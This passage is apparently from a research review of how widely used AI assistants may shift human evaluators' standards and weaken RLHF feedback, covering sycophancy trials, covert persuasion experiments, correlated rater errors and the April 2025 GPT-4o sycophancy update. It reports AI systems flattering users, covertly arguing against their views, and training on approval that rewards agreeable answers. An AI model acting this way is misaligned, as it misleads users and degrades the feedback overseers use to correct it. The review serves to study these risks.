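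Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 other people talk briefly with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, then pick the one they would most like to continue with. Participants picked the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

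A developer who started with equal shares of the three styles and retrained on the conversations people chose would raise the sycophantic share from a third to over half in one round. However, these people had not spent three weeks with a sycophantic system, so the experiment measured a preference they already had, and training on their choices would cater to it. To test whether using such a system shapes preferences, the researchers could have offered the same choice to participants in the longer trial before and after the three weeks.

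### Eight weeks of covert argument

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues, described earlier, also tested whether familiarity makes persuasion easier. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before it tried to persuade anyone. On five-point scales, their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 and their rating of the experience from 3.75 to 3.90. Their trust in AI in general rose less. There was no comparison group without the chatbot, so the increases could have other causes, but they are what we would expect from growing familiarity.

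For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the AI that argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI) in passing, at most once per relevant conversation. Their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The covert version would have changed the result of a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

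Weekly surveys found no sign that the effect accumulated. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. This evidence against accumulation is weaker than it seems, because only a third of the group had encountered the topic after five weeks, and 40% never did.

A comparison within the group is more informative. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often UBI would come up naturally. The third of participants with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the lowest averaged 0.78, but attitudes moved no more in the first group than in the second.

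The effect of the remarks may also have faded within days. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one within a week. However, the people who talked about the economy that week may have differed from the rest.

The platform could persuade people when they discussed a topic at length. In a side test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media, and the chatbot gave some of them a favorable view of it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. In the covert version, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

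### Influence on approval

These results suggest that a company would struggle to quietly shift its users' views on a chosen topic. They are weaker evidence about evaluator shaping, because a chatbot can influence a user's approval in conversations on any topic. The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. Someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have seen it mentioned two or three times, but would have formed some impression of the chatbot's answers in all 80 conversations.

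The covert chatbot also argued against its users' beliefs. Participants who used it were more likely to find it biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Training on approval instead favors answers that users like, which give them less reason to object.

Training for approval may even discourage the strongest kind of persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated covert and openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages, and a public reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on such scores would favor covert persuasion, which barely changed attitudes, over open argument, which changed them most.

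But influence in every conversation does not guarantee a large effect. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial encountered the same level of warmth in all 20 conversations, and they came to rate it less favorably. Constant exposure to warmth thus weakened the loop between outputs and evaluators. Exposure might have a different effect for qualities that people do not notice, such as how often an assistant mentions uncertainty.

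### Users who notice flattery

Some people notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large online forum for ChatGPT users, dating from the second half of 2025. Some users recognized stock praise, such as being told that every question was excellent. Others tested the chatbot by proposing a business idea they knew was bad, presenting their own work as someone else's, or asking the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed. Many checked the answers against a search engine, a book or another chatbot.

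Users who noticed the flattery often found it irritating and lost trust in the system. Some wrote instructions telling it to be critical. Others welcomed the flattery, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concerns and 1.4% was about addiction. The forum shows how users detect flattery, but it can't be used to estimate how many do, because people who post about flattery are more likely than most to have noticed it.

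Several of these methods depend on having something to compare the system with, and regular use could take that away. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough, and expected that a friend or relative would need more effort to understand them. Both effects were small, and the experiment did not track whether participants still talked to a friend or relative afterward.

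Greater capability could also reduce comparison by making errors rarer. A reviewer who checks 20 drafts a day will find an average of two bad ones a day if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, but only one a week if it is wrong 1% of the time. It then makes sense to check less, but the reviewer's confidence is based on the errors they were able to find, and they may extend it to drafts whose errors are harder to see. If they also stop checking drafts whose errors are easy to see, they will not learn when the assistant gets worse. This would weaken the feedback that corrects the system, which is one of the signs of a change in kind. However, participants in the experiment with consistently wrong advisers relied heavily on the AI from the first question, so trust may not need a long record of success.

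Professional evaluators can also learn to ignore a quality that has become easy to produce. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) analyzed 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. In 2018, abstracts with more long, nontechnical words tended to get higher scores (a coefficient of 0.142 in standard deviations). By 2025, after language models had made elaborate prose easy to write, the link had disappeared (−0.015).

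The papers had changed as well as the reviewers, so Zheng compared the human scores with AI reviews of papers from all eight years. One family of models wrote all of these reviews in early 2025 from a single prompt, which means their standard could not have drifted from year to year. Their coefficient stayed at about 0.08. The comparison suggests that human reviewers had come to reward polish less. It does not follow individual reviewers, though, so newcomers may account for some of the change.

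### Measuring drift in evaluators' standards

The trials by Kirk and Ibrahim and their colleagues randomly assigned people to weeks of use, but measured attachment, advice-seeking and opinions of the assigned AI rather than standards. The studies of conference reviews and Chatbot Arena votes measured standards, but could not control which AI systems people had used. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes other controlled trials, lasting three to twelve weeks, on loneliness, intimacy, self-disclosure and the tendency to see chatbots as human. Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety tests miss changes that build up in users because they examine single sessions. They also warn that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may not behave as usual.

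The Arena votes come closest to showing a change within the same person. Chen and colleagues tracked 24,508 voters for at least a month. For a given pair of unchanged models, a voter's chance of rejecting both answers rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. Votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than votes from less experienced people in the same month. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter's next vote harsher, which suggests that standards shift slowly. But the site recognized voters only by network address, and people who vote often may be harsher to begin with.

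Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the question. Researchers would assign people to stronger or weaker AI systems for similar tasks, then ask everyone to rate the same saved pairs of answers. Participants would pick the better answer and also say whether each was acceptable, because on Arena only judgments of acceptability drifted. A follow-up would show how long any change lasted. As of November 2026, this was still a proposal, and none of the trials described here had used this design. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* likewise presents lasting changes in raters as a plausible hypothesis for others to test.

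The same design would work for flattery. Reviewers could use either a sycophantic or a plain assistant for eight weeks, and approve or reject 50 saved drafts from other systems before and after. If approval rates start at about 60% and individuals' true rates drift by around 5 percentage points for other reasons, roughly 210 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 1,900 per group. The smaller trial would be well within the size of trials already run, and the larger would need fewer than twice as many people as Kirk and colleagues assigned to a month of conversations.

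## One system serving a large share of evaluators

A trial of whether an assistant changes reviewers' standards needs some reviewers who have not already spent months using it, and such people are becoming harder to find. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), compared with the 500 million it gave for ChatGPT in April 2025. Earlier in 2026, it also said that people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of the total. But Conlon and Schwardmann note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that several rivals report hundreds of millions of users, and CTV News reported that OpenAI passed a billion active users later than expected because of competition.

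More capable assistants probably attract more users, although price and marketing matter too. Greater capability could therefore strengthen an assistant's influence by extending it to more people, even if the assistant affects each person no more than before.

### What breadth changes

Suppose an assistant makes each reviewer slightly more tolerant of confident claims, by the same amount whether it has a thousand users or a billion. With more users, the developer gets more feedback in each round of training. If one user in a hundred rates one answer a week, a service with 1.2 billion users collects 12 million ratings a week. By the calculation used earlier for warm and plain styles, telling 60.1% approval from 60% takes about 7.5 million ratings, which this service could collect within a week. A service with a hundredth of the users would need more than a year. A large user base therefore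 lets blind selection act on tiny advantages, including those that come from small flaws in people's judgment.

A widely used system also exposes many evaluators to the same tendencies. A reviewer, the colleague they ask for a second opinion and the manager who checks their work may all use the same assistant. If it tends to leave minor risks out of its drafts, all three may get used to their absence. Someone who used a different assistant, or none, would be more likely to object to the omission.

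### Why a thousand raters can be worth ten

Developers average many ratings because individual errors tend to cancel out, but this works well only if the errors are independent. Suppose n raters score a draft, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The 1 comes from each rater's own error, and (n − 1)ρ from what that error has in common with the errors of the n − 1 others. For independent raters, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated raters are therefore worth only

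n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 raters and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10.

| Number of raters | Worth at ρ = 0.001 | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ, the average of any number of raters is no more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent raters. If each rater is typically off by 20 points out of 100, the average of 1,000 independent raters is typically off by 0.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is typically off by 6.4 points, and increasing the number of raters to a million reduces this only to 6.3.

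The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, and raters' errors can be correlated for reasons unrelated to AI, such as shared instructions. But an AI system that many raters use adds a common source of error. In the simplest case, raters pass on the system's verdict as their own. If a fifth of them did so and the system gave them all the same score, the panel would be no more reliable than 25 independent raters, whatever its size.

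Averaging over many drafts removes the shared errors the formula describes, because they raise the scores of some drafts and lower the scores of others, but it does not remove a constant shift. If every rater has come to score confident drafts 3 points too high, the average for those drafts is 3 points too high however many raters there are. With a shift of b, the expected squared error is b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], and adding raters shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/n term.

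A shared shift does less damage if it affects all answers equally, because raters who mark every draft down by 3 points still rank the drafts correctly. Chatbot Arena voters seem to have shifted in this way, since they rejected more pairs of answers but picked the stronger model as often as before. A shift distorts training on comparisons when it favors one kind of answer over another.

### When most evaluators have been exposed

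Feedback can correct a system only if enough evaluators still object to its faults. Suppose an assistant rarely mentions uncertainty, and 45% of the evaluators who use it prefer a careful answer to a confident one, compared with 55% of those who don't use it. If 10% of evaluators use the assistant, the careful answer gets 54% of all votes. If 40% use it, the careful answer gets 51%, and if 60% use it, 49%.

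In an ideal RLHF run with the pressure β at 10, careful answers would rise from half of all outputs to 60% in the 40% case, but fall to 40% in the 60% case. The assistant affects each user equally in both cases, yet with more users, training strengthens the fault instead of correcting it. This reversal would meet the fourth test for a change in kind, although it comes from the number of users rather than a new ability. It also requires a large enough effect on each person. If exposure lowered the preference for careful answers only from 55% to 51%, training would keep favoring them even if everyone used the assistant.

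Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for beliefs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, N − 1 users and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which combines the users' estimates. The AI gives each user a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own estimates, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

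With N users and weights λ₁ and λ₂, new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. If it is above 1, repetition raises confidence faster than real evidence accumulates, and the group settles on a false value. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

The number of users matters in this model only if the AI treats each additional user as new evidence. If it gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂ regardless of the number of users. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. Their model also leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking.

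### Whether AI use makes people more alike

Qiu and colleagues looked for this loop in 837,989 conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Over a year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. They call this early-stage evidence because they could not establish why the drops occurred. Users' messages are also only an indirect sign of what they believe.

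The evidence on writing is clearer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and AI models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after reading an expert's comments, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then compared the texts using numerical representations of their meaning. The students had made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct grammar.

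In another experiment by Abdulhai and White's team, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had an AI write much of their essay took a neutral position 69% more often than those without AI. Those who used the AI mainly for information or criticism wrote essays much like those written without it. But participants chose how much to rely on the AI, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

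The 2025 review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* argues that people adopt the models' tendency toward the average in their own language, which reinforces that tendency. Neither experiment tested this, because both examined texts written with AI help.

Judgments matter more than essays for evaluator shaping. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, Abdulhai and colleagues also compared a review that a detection tool classified as human with one it classified as AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones (the paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point). The AI-generated reviews commented less on clarity and relevance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. The tool classified 21% of that year's reviews as AI-generated. Reviewers who submit such text,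 like raters who pass on a system's verdict, can change the feedback without changing their own standards.

People can also make more similar decisions because they have learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 US adults ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that included forecasting a company's earnings and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after a few minutes of discussion with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected such conversations to push people's decisions further apart.

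The conversations instead narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, though a version of the AI instructed to be more supportive narrowed it less. They also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Some of the convergence therefore came from better information, which can reduce raters' errors instead of making them more correlated. The decision about sharing money had no right answer, so it is unclear whether participants converged on a better choice or merely on the AI's.

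In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people facing moral dilemmas conformed about as much to AI advice that came with reasons as to the answers of a human group. But 56% of participants' spoken answers in the human group differed sharply from those they wrote on their own forms, compared with 2.6% among people given the reasoned AI advice. When people go along with a group only in public, their private ratings can still correct it. Such hidden dissent was much rarer with AI advice, perhaps because nobody felt pressure to please the AI in public.

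### The GPT-4o update

A single update to a widely used system can, within two days, change what hundreds of millions of evaluators read. The best-documented example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI said it combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

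Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and an A/B test, but none of these specifically tracked sycophancy. The automated test results were generally good. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which would all tend to improve if people enjoyed being flattered. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

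OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

User feedback helped reveal the problem after the release, although users' reactions in the A/B test had counted in the update's favor. A standard that did not depend on ratings made the difference. OpenAI compared the model's behavior with the company's own expectations, and its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

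The update's wide use may also have made the problem easier to notice. If only one user in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have heard from 50,000 people. Users could also compare the update with the version they had used a few days earlier. If the same change had happened gradually over a year, they would have had no such contrast, and their standards might have shifted along with the model. Restoring the old model would not have reversed that shift. In its accounts of the update, OpenAI does not address whether it had any lasting effect on users.

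### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a platform can change the people who use it:

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over all people u in U

Here z(u) is data about person u, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the platform took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The formula averages this distance over everyone in the group U, then takes the largest average that any available action could produce (sup, for supremum). Performative power therefore measures how much a platform could change people's data, whether or not it does.

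z(u) could be the percentage of a fixed set of saved drafts that evaluator u approves. An update that raised this percentage by 10 points for half of evaluators and lowered it by 10 points for the other half would leave the average unchanged, but performative power would be at least 10 points.

Measuring such opposite changes is difficult because nobody can observe the same evaluator both with and without the update. A randomized trial compares the averages of two groups, which in this example would be equal. It can show that a platform has at least a certain amount of power, but not that it has none. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers can also use the measure to quantify the effect of something a platform has already done. They could in principle do this for the GPT-4o update.

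Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering people. They compare a firm that fits its predictions to existing data with one that also considers how its predictions will change the data, for instance by running A/B tests. The second firm's average loss is at most 4LP lower, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data and P is the firm's performative power. If P is close to zero, a firm can treat people's preferences as fixed, as standard RLHF does, with almost no increase in its average loss.

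Competition reduces this power. In one version of the model, each person picks one of C firms at random, so each firm has 1/C of a monopoly's power. In a stricter version, people always choose whichever of two interchangeable services treats them better, and neither firm has any power. But if the firms collude, together they have the power of a monopoly. AI developers might produce a similar result without colluding, if similar data and ratings gave their systems the same tendencies.

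### Whether rival systems would help

Competing AI systems can correct one another's faults only if those faults differ. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all of them moved essays in a similar direction. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that, on average, the models were about as sycophantic as the AI in their experiment. They found no trend toward more sycophancy over time, and their participants rated the more sycophantic version of the AI less useful. Competition may therefore limit sycophancy without eliminating it.

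Evaluators who can choose between systems can also sort themselves by opinion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked with AI assistants that expressed different opinions. Participants preferred the assistants that agreed with them and found those assistants more trustworthy and competent. If evaluators choose systems this way, their errors may be less correlated overall, but each system will get most of its feedback from people who already agree with it.

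### Keeping something to compare with

A developer can create a comparison group by keeping some randomly chosen users on an older version. The group can be small, since the earlier calculation required 37,500 people in each group to detect a one-point change, and that is only 0.003% of 1.2 billion. The comparison measures only the effect the newer version has added, because the older one may have changed its users too. People who avoid AI altogether would make a worse comparison group, because they probably differ from users in other ways.

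Keeping the comparison group unexposed is harder, because its members read reports that colleagues wrote with the newer version and may use other assistants with the same tendencies. If half of the effect reaches them indirectly, the measured difference will be half as large, and the developer will need about 150,000 people in each group to detect it. If all of it reaches them, the two groups will not differ, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the update had no effect.

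Researchers can avoid this problem by showing evaluators saved drafts that people first judged before the system's release. Abdulhai and colleagues used the essays from 2021 as a similar baseline for writing. But researchers couldn't tell from a change in judgment whether the old or new standard was better. Old judgments also become less useful as people give AI systems new kinds of work.

Outcomes that do not depend on opinion can help decide which standard is better. Suppose approval of AI-written programs rises from 60% to 70%, while the share that crash in use stays the same. The extra approval then has little to do with reliability. Outcomes such as crashes and blood pressure readings can expose an error that every evaluator shares, but many essays and much personal advice have no comparable outcome. For these, developers depend more on old judgments and on evaluators whom the system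 has not yet influenced.
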